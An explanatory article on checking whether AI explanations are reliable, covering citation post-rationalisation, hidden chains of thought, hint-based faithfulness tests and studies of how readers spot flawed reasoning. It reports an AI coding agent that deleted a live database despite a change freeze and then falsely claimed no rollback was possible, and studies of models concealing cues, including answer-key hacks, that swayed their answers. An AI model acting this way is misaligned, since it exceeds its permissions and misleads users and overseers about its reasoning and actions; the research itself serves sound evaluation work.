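# How ordinary users can check whether an AI system's explanations are reliable

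## What an AI explanation claims and what the user cannot see

An AI explanation is a statement of why an AI system gave a particular answer or decision. It may come from the system itself or from its provider, the company or public body that runs the system and controls what users see of it. Lenders and employers use AI systems to sort applications, and social networks use them to choose advertisements. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to generate new text. People use explanations when they contest a refusal or decide whether to follow advice. They can almost never see the process that produced the answer or decision, so a false explanation can look the same to them as a true one.

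Suppose a woman applies online for a loan, and the lender turns her down within seconds, saying that her debts are high for her income and that she opened her bank account less than a year ago. A man who already has a loan asks a chatbot whether to repay it early or put the money into savings. The chatbot recommends savings and, when he asks why, says that his loan carries a charge for early repayment. She can look up her debts and he can read his contract, but neither can see whether those facts affected the lender's decision or the chatbot's recommendation.

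### The forms an explanation takes

The applicant's list of reasons for a decision can be read strictly or loosely. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, adopt a strict reading, in which a reason explains a decision only if the decision follows wherever the reason holds. "Refused because your debts exceed 40% of your income" then applies to every applicant with such debts, and a single one who was accepted would refute it. A lender might mean only that her debts counted against her along with other things. That looser claim is harder to disprove, but it is also less useful to her.

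A lender can instead tell an applicant that her application would have succeeded with €3,000 less debt. This is a prediction, and it doesn't explain how the system weighed her case. She could test it by paying off €3,000 and applying again, if she has the money and the lender has not replaced its model in the meantime.

The chatbot's remark about the repayment charge is a self-explanation, which is text that a language model writes about its own answer. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is text produced while working towards an answer. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, describes text in which the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops what fails. The chain of thought can shape the final answer because the model writes it first, whereas a self-explanation written after the answer cannot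 have shaped it. The chain of thought is therefore more likely to record what caused the answer, though nothing guarantees that it does, and users often see only a summary of it.

Some chatbots fetch documents before they answer, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and add source links to what they write. Each link implies both that the page supports the sentence and that the system got the sentence from the page.

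### Faithful, correct and plausible

Either of those claims can be true without the other, and the field has separate words for them. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output. It is correct if its statements about the world are true, whether or not they helped produce the output. It is plausible if readers find it convincing, even if it is neither faithful nor correct.

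Citations are the clearest example of an explanation that can be correct but unfaithful. Suppose the man asks the chatbot what a typical early repayment charge is. The model gives a figure it learned in training, then cites a page that happens to give the same figure. Everything he can check is true, but the page played no part in the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation, and in their experiment up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing test and found post-rationalisation in roughly one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. The 57% is an upper limit and the two teams ran different tests, so the lower figure doesn't show that citations have improved. Khan and Bhuyan also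 compared an ordinary model with three search agents trained from it by rewarding right answers. The agents post-rationalised about as often as the original model, and one did slightly worse, so this training did not make their citations more faithful.

Even if the figure is right, how the model produced it matters to the man because he will probably ask another question. If the model answers from memory and then adds links, a good link today is no evidence that the next answer will match its source when memory and source differ.

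In the opposite case, an explanation is faithful but false. Suppose the model did advise saving because of the repayment charge, but the user's contract contains no such charge. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out this combination of a wrong output and an explanation that accurately reflects the reasoning behind it. Such an explanation is still useful because it identifies the false premise. The user can check that premise against his contract, and correcting it should change the advice.

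Readers can judge only one of these qualities, plausibility, by reading an explanation, and their judgment depends heavily on who they are. In Herrewijnen and colleagues' medical example, a layperson finds an explanation full of technical terms convincing, while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues also give reasons to expect language models' explanations to be highly plausible regardless of their other qualities. Developers optimise the models for coherent and helpful replies, and the models tend to agree with the user.

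### What the provider knows and the user does not

Users of a remote service have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model's internals. Le Merrer and Trédan show that the refused applicant can still confirm that the stated reason is true of her and that it fits the decision she received. She cannot confirm that the reason leads to refusal in general, because she has only one decision and one explanation, both about herself. Le Merrer and Trédan also prove that a provider can always pass those two checks while hiding its real reasons.

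The provider knows which model produced an output, but the user may not. According to a 26 October 2026 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, some subscribers may see the model GPT-6.1 Terra where the default presets would otherwise offer GPT-6.1 Sol. Two people who ask the same question under the same preset may therefore be using different models, in which case a difference between their answers reveals little about either explanation.

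Chatbots also follow instructions that the user didn't write. A business that builds a chat service on someone else's model writes a message that the model reads before the user's, and it can include rules about what to recommend or avoid. If a bank ran the man's chatbot and had told it to favour the bank's savings accounts, a faithful explanation would have to mention that instruction, but he would have no way to notice if it were left out.

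The user also cannot see all the data that the provider holds on them. The applicant knows what she typed into the form, but not what else the lender attached to her name. According to Le Merrer and Trédan, a platform's user profile can contain, for example, basic demographics, political affiliation, purchases and residential details. Any of these can be an input to a decision, and she will not think to ask about a factor if she does not know the system has it.

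Other people's results may be the most useful information a user lacks. Le Merrer and Trédan compare the provider to a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives another reason. A person who is turned away cannot expose him alone, but anti-discrimination groups can do so by sending several people who differ only in skin colour and comparing how he treats them. A provider already has the results to make such a comparison across every user it has served, while each user sees only their own.

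### What providers show of a model's reasoning

Providers document their handling of the chain of thought fairly well in guides for developers, the people who build applications on a model. These include Anthropic's guide, OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Google's guide to its Gemini models, xAI's *Model Capabilities* and *Thinking Mode* from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's page still recommends GPT-5.5, so it may not reflect the company's newest models.

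| Provider | Reasoning text that the developer can get | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary, never the raw text | Newer models return no readable reasoning until the developer asks for the summary |
| OpenAI | A summary, never the raw text | No summary unless the developer asks |
| Google | A summary of the "raw thoughts" | No summary unless the developer asks |
| xAI | Encrypted reasoning | Grok 4.7 returns the encrypted text with every response |
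| DeepSeek | The chain of thought itself | Comes with the answer, since thinking mode is on by default |

A person using an app sees at most what the developer passes on. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to models that anyone can download and run, tells developers not to show users the model's raw reasoning. The reasoning might contain harmful content or reveal things the developer wants to keep private, such as the rules in the model's instructions. According to the guide, ChatGPT shows a summary from a second model, which also screens out harmful content.

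The chain of thought may leave out what really drove the answer, and the summary may then leave out part of the chain of thought. Anthropic says that a different model writes its summaries and that they preserve the key ideas, but a user who sees only the summary cannot check it against the original. Asking the model to spell out its reasoning in its reply may not help, because Anthropic warns that several of its newest models may refuse. Developers can see how long the reasoning was, because providers count it in tokens (words or pieces of words) and bill for it. In OpenAI's sample record, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced were reasoning.

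Anthropic used to show more of its models' thinking. According to a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full thinking, and developers who needed the same from the Claude 4 models could contact the sales team. The current guide lists no setting that returns the raw text.

OpenAI gave its reasons for hiding the chain of thought when it released o1, its first model of this kind, in 2024. Simon Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company as weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. Willison takes "competitive advantage" to mean that rivals could train their own models on the text, and he objects to the policy as someone who builds on these models. The Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) objects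 more broadly that hiding the text also determines whether the people who depend on a system can interpret it, and whether auditors, the outside parties who test systems on others' behalf, can do so after release. The provider's commercial worry is real, but the policy takes away a text that users could have compared with the answer.

### Three causes of a bad explanation

Suppose the refused applicant learns that a neighbour with heavier debts and a newer account got the loan. On the strict reading, the list of reasons she was given is wrong. But the neighbour's loan doesn't show that the lender lied, because explanations go wrong for at least three different reasons and she can't tell which one applies.

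The lender may have a motive to mislead. Le Merrer and Trédan describe two kinds. The law may forbid the use of a factor such as age or sex, so a provider that admits to using it risks prosecution. Or the provider may want to protect a business secret, stop applicants from gaming the system or avoid bad press. The provider also has the means to mislead. In the hiring example in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024), the company that wants to look fair controls both the model and the method that explains it. A provider can also mislead without inventing anything. Le Merrer and Trédan cite an earlier study of Facebook's button for explaining why a user was seeing an advertisement, which found the explanations "incomplete" and potentially misleading.

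If a provider has a motive to mislead users, asking it for another explanation is close to useless, because the provider writes that one too. Users need evidence the provider doesn't control, such as the decisions other people received or the findings of an auditor with enough access to examine the model directly.

An honest lender can also give bad reasons if its explanation method fits the model poorly. Complex models do not explain their decisions, so engineers use a second program to produce reasons. LIME, a widely used one, makes many altered copies of a single case, runs the model on each copy and fits a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to the results. The user receives a local explanation from the simpler model. This is a rule meant to describe how the original model behaves in cases close to hers, but it can be wrong about many of them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure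 the error as the share of nearby cases in which the rule and the original model disagree. If the rule predicts refusal for 1,000 similar applicants and the model accepts 150 of them, the error is 15%.

The size of the neighbourhood also matters. A rule that covers only the applicant has no error, but she learns nothing from it beyond the decision she already has.

The check measures how closely an explanation matches the model's behaviour, so it doesn't require proving that anyone lied. The provider can run it on its own model, but outsiders can attempt it only with many decisions about similar cases. A good result doesn't clear a provider that has a motive to mislead. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that a rule can match the model closely and still mislead in a targeted way.

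A chatbot may also be unable to report its own workings. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a language model writes its self-explanation by the same process that wrote the answer, without access to any record of how that process went. If they are right, the man who asks "why?" gets new text giving the sort of reason that would support saving, which may or may not match how the model reached its answer. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer. Their opinion paper gives reasons to doubt self-explanations but does not show how often they are wrong.

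If they are right, a provider's honesty is no help on its own. A lender that conceals a factor in its decision has a record of it, which a court or regulator might obtain, but the company behind a chatbot may have no more accurate account of the advice than the one the model wrote. The remaining option is to test the explanation against the chatbot's behaviour. The user can tell the chatbot that the loan has no repayment charge, ask again, and see whether the advice changes. This should be done more than once, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

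## How well chatbots' explanations match their behaviour

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database and then told its user that he could not restore it, but a rollback (a return to an earlier version) worked. The agent came from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language requests, and the user was Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes to the live system. In a post that appears in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the agent had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version.

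The agent also explained the deletion, writing that it had panicked when its queries came back empty and had run commands without permission. Lemkin could check the statement about the rollback by trying one, but he had no similar way to check the claim that the agent panicked, which is about what went on inside the model. The source for the agent's messages is Lemkin's own posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

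A month later the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When users asked why, Grok gave several different reasons. Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) lists a statement by Grok that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, technical bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct, and wrong answers that users had flagged. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know why it had happened. X gave no official explanation, so outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations, if any, was right. A user who asked only once would have seen one confident reason and no sign that Grok had also given others.

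These cases show that chatbots can explain their own behaviour inaccurately, but not how often they do. To measure that, researchers need cases in which they already know what influenced the answer.

### Planting a hint in the question

Researchers can test a model's explanations by trying to influence its answer in a known way. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, record its choice, and then ask again with a cue in the prompt that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the cue probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

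In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test, with cues that included answers the prompt credited to a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left the cue out also tended to be longer, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

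*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which also describes both of those studies, extended the test to 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, once without a hint and six times with different hints. For each question, Young picked one of the three wrong options at random and made all six hints point to it. A hint counted as influential only if the model changed its answer to the hinted one.

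The five written hints did this in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. The sixth hint, which moved the target to the top of the list of options, rarely worked, so Young left it out of the comparison between hints. Young used two methods to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledged the hint. In the main method, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched each text for telltale phrases and, if it found none, sent the text to a panel of three other models. The table gives the share of influenced cases that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

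| What the hint tells the model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
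| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By the judge's count, the models were least likely to acknowledge hints that work by social pressure. Users supply such hints without meaning to. If the man with the loan mentions that his accountant favours savings, the chatbot may recommend savings for that reason and leave it out of its explanation. Whether a hint helps or harms the answer may also affect how often a model mentions it. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

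The two methods differ most on the professor. The phrase search passes any chain of thought that repeats words such as "the professor believes", even if the model then argues for the same option on unrelated grounds. The judge checks whether the reasoning relies on the professor's view. The choice of method affects the ranking of the models as well as the totals. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by phrase search, with 98.9%, and seventh by the judge's count, with 68.3%. Young checked neither method against human readers, so the study doesn't show which is more accurate.

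Results also vary between studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's main count, nearly twice the figure Anthropic reported. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. These reasons have little to do with how open the model is about what influenced it. To interpret a single "faithfulness score" for a chatbot, a user needs to know which hints and which counting method produced it.

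Young also searched for words that refer to the hint, checking the chain of thought separately from the final answer, which is the part every user sees. About 87.5% of the chains of thought contained such words, compared with about 28.6% of the answers. The gap was widest in Step-3.5-Flash. It was almost as wide in OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B, where 93.0% of the chains of thought and none of the answers contained such words. Qwen3.5-27B had one of the smallest gaps, with figures of 99.3% and 79.9%.

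Young thinks the gap suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers, but the evidence could have a simpler explanation. The prompt asked the models to select one option, so a reply that only named the option would count as not mentioning the hint, even if the model suppressed nothing. Young also acknowledges that word counts are approximate. A stronger test would ask each model to explain its choice and then check that explanation. Still, whatever the reason, someone who sees only the answer will usually find no mention of the hint.

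A reader who sees the full chain of thought may still miss the omission. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) includes an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. It first answered a maths problem with option E. When given a hint pointing to the correct option, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that looked like ordinary working and never mentioned the hint.

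Angdembay and colleagues also tested automatic detectors on about 1,300 chains of thought from four small or older models. Human annotators had labelled each one as faithful or unfaithful, and had found unfaithful reasoning behind 45% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. The best detector was a language model that read the question and the reasoning. Given one faithful and one unfaithful chain of thought, both with right answers, it would rate the unfaithful one as more suspect about 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When both answers were wrong, the figure fell to about 68%, and none of the simpler statistical measures did detectably better than guessing. Such a tool would therefore help users least when the chatbot is wrong.

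### Predicting the next answer

A hint test checks whether an explanation mentions one known influence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests will stop providing evidence as models improve, because better models won't be swayed by planted hints. Open-weight models are still swayed, since Young's hints changed between a fifth and almost half of the answers, depending on the model. Hint tests also don't measure what an explanation gets right. Mayne and colleagues measure this directly by checking whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next.

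If the repayment charge on the man's loan really is why the chatbot recommends savings, knowing this should help him predict its advice to someone whose loan has no charge. An explanation's simulatability is how well someone who has read it can predict the system's output on related inputs.

In the experiment, a model reads a short description of, say, a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the description, the answer, and a description of a similar patient. It predicts the first model's answer about the similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the second case, and its answer is compared with each prediction.

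The choice of similar case matters a great deal. Earlier tests often inserted random words or changed a single feature, which can produce a patient who makes no medical sense or miss how two features act together. Mayne and colleagues instead picked real records that differ from the original in at most two features. They took 1,000 pairs of records from each of seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results of five predictor models so that the outcome wouldn't depend on any single predictor.

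A raw gain in accuracy would be unfair to models that are easy to predict anyway, because a predictor that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve. The measure therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

Normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose the predictors get 700 of 1,000 cases right without explanations and 790 with them. Accuracy rises by 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalized gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The explanations reduce the number of mistakes from 300 to 210. The score would be 100% if every prediction were right with explanations, zero if the explanations made no difference, and negative if they made predictions less accurate.

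All 18 models had positive normalized gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. In raw terms, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The result also held when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave better explanations, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the commercial models, so paying for a larger model may not get a user better explanations. More reasoning effort brought little improvement.

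The gain varied widely around the average, depending on the topic. Explanations helped most on diabetes, with a normalized gain of 42.8%, and least on moral dilemmas, with 6.0%. For some combinations of model and dataset, the gain was indistinguishable from zero, and for others the explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues also counted "highly misleading" explanations, meaning those for which all five predictors made a wrong prediction. These made up roughly 5% to 15% of the total. The smallest open models were at the upper end, while GPT-5.2 had 7.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 had 6.4%. At the last two rates, about one in 15 explanations would be highly misleading.

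In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. The predictors reasonably expected the same choice when the men and women swapped places, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. The stated principle sounds neutral, and a reader who saw only the first answer would have no reason to doubt it.

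Mayne and colleagues found that in most cases models did not mislead more about sex, race and other legally protected traits than about other traits, although developers train them to avoid appearing biased. When a model estimated people's incomes, changes in education and occupation raised the rate of highly misleading explanations, while changes in sex, race and age did not. The researchers conclude that most of the failures reflect the difficulty of putting a complicated judgment into words. This is some evidence against deliberate deception, but a refused applicant whose education weighed in the decision would still be misled.

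Every answer in the experiment is a choice between two options, and nearly every case is a row of recorded facts written out as sentences. The man with the loan, by contrast, gets several paragraphs of advice. Mayne and colleagues describe the extension to free text as an open problem. Their predictors are also language models, and people may predict better or worse from the same explanation. The models giving the explanations had no evident reason to conceal anything, so a good score is little evidence about a chatbot whose provider has told it to favour certain products.

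### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

Herrewijnen and colleagues, who argued that a language model has no record of how it reached its answer, also doubt that experiments like these can establish whether an explanation is faithful. Most such tests change the input and observe what happens to the output. This method makes sense if a model gives the same answer whenever it reasons in the same way, if similar inputs lead to similar reasoning, and if each part of the input contributes separately.

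Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models break all three assumptions. Answers vary from run to run, and deleting a comma can change an answer even though the question still means the same thing to a person. Models can also rely on what they learned in training instead of the input. Some still label a text positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses sentiment.

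These objections have some force against hint tests. Young ran each prompt only once, and a model whose answers vary between runs might switch to the hinted option by chance. The test would then count the model's chain of thought as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no influence. Young reduced this risk by using the least random setting, but a better test would repeat each question several times before concluding that the hint changed the answer.

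Another common test does worse. It deletes steps from a model's chain of thought and treats a large effect on the answer as a sign of faithful reasoning. When Angdembay and colleagues compared it with human labels, it ranked unfaithful reasoning above faithful reasoning about 65% of the time. They suggest that a model that has solved the problem can still recover the answer with a step missing, whereas removing a step from a made-up justification changes the answer.

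Mayne and colleagues' test holds up better. Herrewijnen and colleagues do not discuss simulatability, because they regard it as rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so their criticisms apply to it only indirectly. The test deletes nothing, uses real records, and allows for two features that act together. Random answers limit the score, and Mayne and colleagues estimated by how much. They had two models answer every second case many times, then calculated the score of a predictor that always chose the most likely answer. This ceiling was 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whose actual score was 34.9%, and 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose actual score was 35.6%. Randomness therefore explains some of the shortfall for both models, but not most of it.

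The two sides also mean different things by "faithful". Herrewijnen and colleagues use it for an explanation that reflects the process that produced the answer, which is close to the sense used here so far, while Mayne and colleagues use it for one that helps an observer predict the model. An explanation can help with prediction without reflecting the process, as one of Mayne and colleagues' experiments shows. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. A Claude model cannot report what happened inside a GPT-5 model, because it has only the question and the answer. The replacement explanations still helped observers predict the original model, with normalized gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, depending on the family.

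Self-explanations had normalized gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, beating outsiders' explanations by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across all five model families. Mayne and colleagues see this as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Even the Gemma 3 models had the advantage, although they write no chain of thought to consult. This is evidence against the claim that a model has no access to how it decides. But the advantage is small. An outsider's sensible guess provided about nine tenths of the predictive value, so a normalized gain of 35% does not mean that the explanation is 35% faithful in the stricter sense.

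How much this matters depends on what the user wants from the explanation. If the man wants to know how the chatbot's advice would change with his circumstances, a good guess at its reasons may be nearly as useful as a true report of them. But if he suspects that the bank has instructed the chatbot to sell savings accounts, he needs the true report, and neither test shows that he would get it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend reading a self-explanation as an argument to weigh on its merits, not as an account of how the model decided. For the man, that means looking up the repayment charge and doing the sums himself.

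### Statements about the model's own state

The Replit agent's remark about panicking describes the model's supposed state, not its reason for an answer. Chatbots make milder statements of this kind when they say they are unsure or now feel more confident. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such statements stay the same when only the wording around a task changes.

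Four models took part: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt and gave a new reason each time. The instructions did not say the task was impossible. With every action, the model had to describe its state in a few words and rate its strain from 1 to 7. In half of the 80 main runs, it also had a tool described as clearing internal caches and returning the system to a neutral state, which had no effect on the task. In the other half, it had a plain tool for checking the system's status.

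After a model used the reset tool, its next strain rating was 1.17 points lower on average. In one typical case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3, though the task was still hopeless. Ratings fell less or not at all after models used the status tool. For GPT-5.1, whose ratings were low from the start, the difference between the two tools was small enough to be due to chance.

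In further runs, Szeider traced the effect mainly to the tool's description. The ratings still fell by 1.29 points when Szeider kept the description but made the tool's reply neutral. Szeider then told the models to ignore such language and report only on their progress. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

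Szeider offers two interpretations without choosing between them. The models may have written whatever fitted a story about relief, which would make the reports unfaithful. Or the description may have changed something in the models' processing, which they then reported accurately, much as a patient can truthfully report less pain after taking a sugar pill. Either way, the ratings didn't show how the task was going.

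This does not contradict the positive findings of Mayne and colleagues, who tested reasons for answers, not ratings of strain. In early experiments, they also found that explanations tended to be more helpful when the model stated higher confidence, which might tempt a user to trust the confident ones. Szeider did not test stated confidence but warns that it could shift in the same way as strain ratings, and advises developers to check whether it rises after an empty message such as "calibration complete".

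## What people catch by reading an explanation and following its sources

Most people who get an explanation from a chatbot just read it, and some open a link, but most will never plant a hint in a question or ask a second model to make predictions. Reading an explanation and following its links take no technical skill, and several teams have measured how much people learn from these two checks.

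*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes a prediction test like the one Mayne and colleagues ran with language models, but with 28 human volunteers. Each volunteer read a yes/no question and the answer that GPT-4, a model from 2023, gave. They then guessed how GPT-4 would answer a related question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

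Random guessing would get half the answers right. The accuracy figures cover 700 follow-up questions, so the gain is only 14 more correct guesses, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth warn that their study is too small to measure slight effects well. Still, the volunteers became much more confident that they could predict GPT-4 without becoming much better at it.

The average gain was small, but it varied with the type of follow-up question. When the follow-up added a supporting fact to the original question, volunteers were right 76% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it. When it reversed an assumption behind the original, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The explanations brought almost no gain on follow-ups written by language models, and accuracy fell slightly on those written by one of the three models.

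The volunteers also wrote down how they made each guess. Explanations helped when they contained a rule the volunteer could apply to the new question. They were little use when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not covered. Some explanations misled volunteers. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

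The man with the loan can use this when he reads the chatbot's advice. "Keep the loan if the repayment charge is more than the interest you would save" is a rule he could use to guess what the chatbot would tell his sister. A paragraph on the benefits of savings might make him feel just as well informed, but it wouldn't help him guess the advice she would get.

Hong and Roth also had a language model make the same predictions, and it matched the humans only about 60% of the time. Tests that use models in place of human readers may therefore be a poor guide to what people get from an explanation.

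### Which errors readers notice

Spotting a mistake on the page might be easier than predicting the next answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether 800 people recruited online could spot mistakes in a model's reasoning. Each person saw one picture with a short text about a moral situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers had checked the reasoning for errors and then damaged some of it by removing a necessary step, adding a statement that conflicted with another, or inserting a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text. Participants then answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

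When the reasoning contained a contradiction, 69.0% of readers reported an error, as did 66.3% when it contained an invented detail, but only 39.4% did when it was missing a step. The last figure probably overstates how many people noticed the missing step, because 15.5% of those who read sound reasoning also reported an error. Readers answered only yes or no, so some of those who reported an error could have been objecting to something else.

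Park and colleagues offer two reasons why omissions are harder to find. First, readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but not to a missing step. Second, people routinely leave obvious steps out of ordinary arguments, and listeners fill them in without asking whether they are true. "Your loan has a charge for early repayment, so put the money into savings" sounds complete, but it depends on the unstated premise that repaying early would cost the man more than it saved him. He may well supply that premise without doing the sum.

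People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who read reasoning without one, averaging 3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale. Those who reported the error averaged 1.99. Among people who read reasoning with a missing step, 27.5% overlooked the problem and either agreed strongly with the verdict or trusted the model highly. The share was about half that for contradictions and invented details.

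Tone also affected how often people reported errors. The researchers reworded the reasoning to sound hesitant (using words such as "might") or certain (using words such as "definitely"). Across sound and damaged reasoning, 50.4% of people who read a hesitant version reported an error, compared with 40.5% of those who read a confident one, though trust in the model hardly changed. Tone had the strongest effect on error reports when the reasoning was missing a step. Park and colleagues also examined the unedited reasoning of six models that can process images. Missing steps were the most common error, and the models used confident wording more often than hesitant wording.

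A user could ask a second chatbot to look for errors, but the wording of the request matters. The checking model found 31% of the missing steps when given a general request and 79% when given a description of the types of error to look for. In both cases, it wrongly flagged 20% of the sound reasoning. Asking specifically about missing premises raised the share of missing steps found to 90%, but the model then wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning. Park and colleagues leave open whether similar prompts would help human readers.

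People often miss even the errors they find most easily when nobody has asked them to look. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people hard factual questions, along with answers from a fictional AI assistant. For the wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why each was correct, and three of the 12 explanations contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent.

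The two experiments used different material, so their figures are not directly comparable. A likely reason for the gap is that Park and colleagues asked everyone whether there was an error, while Kim and colleagues only asked participants to answer the question. Ordinary chatbot use is closer to Kim and colleagues' experiment. A reader who deliberately looks for contradictions will probably do better than their participants did.

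A false explanation can also change what people already believe. Danry, Potaranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 people to each rate how true they thought 20 news headlines or trivia statements were, on a scale from 1 to 5. After each rating, an AI system gave its own verdict, honest for some statements and deceptive for others, and the participant could revise the rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation for it.

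Across 11,780 ratings, deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong verdict alone did. People who tend to think analytically were not reliably less susceptible. The explanations were less convincing when they were logically invalid, meaning they seemed to support the verdict but didn't.

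Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people logic would help. It probably would, but only against some false explanations. In one of their examples, a chatbot blames vaccine production for the climate crisis, saying that two manufacturing processes release greenhouse gases. Vaccine makers do use both processes, and the conclusion would follow if they emitted enough gas. But there is no evidence for the claim about emissions, and a reader can find that out only by looking beyond the explanation.

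### Explanations that let the reader verify the answer

Fok and Weld's central claim in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) is that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the AI system's answer is correct. Their demanding benchmark is that a person and an AI system should do better together than either would alone.

They illustrate the argument with a maze. An AI system reports that there is a way through. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the system or solve the maze. If the system also draws the route, the user can follow the line and see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. The user can then accept the good routes and spend time only on the bad ones, so the user and the system together can outperform the user alone, even if the system makes more mistakes than the user.

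This works because checking a route is much easier than finding one. A route that runs into a wall proves that the explanation is wrong, but not that the maze has no exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them is little help. Fok and Weld expect that the user would need to see the shortest route to each.

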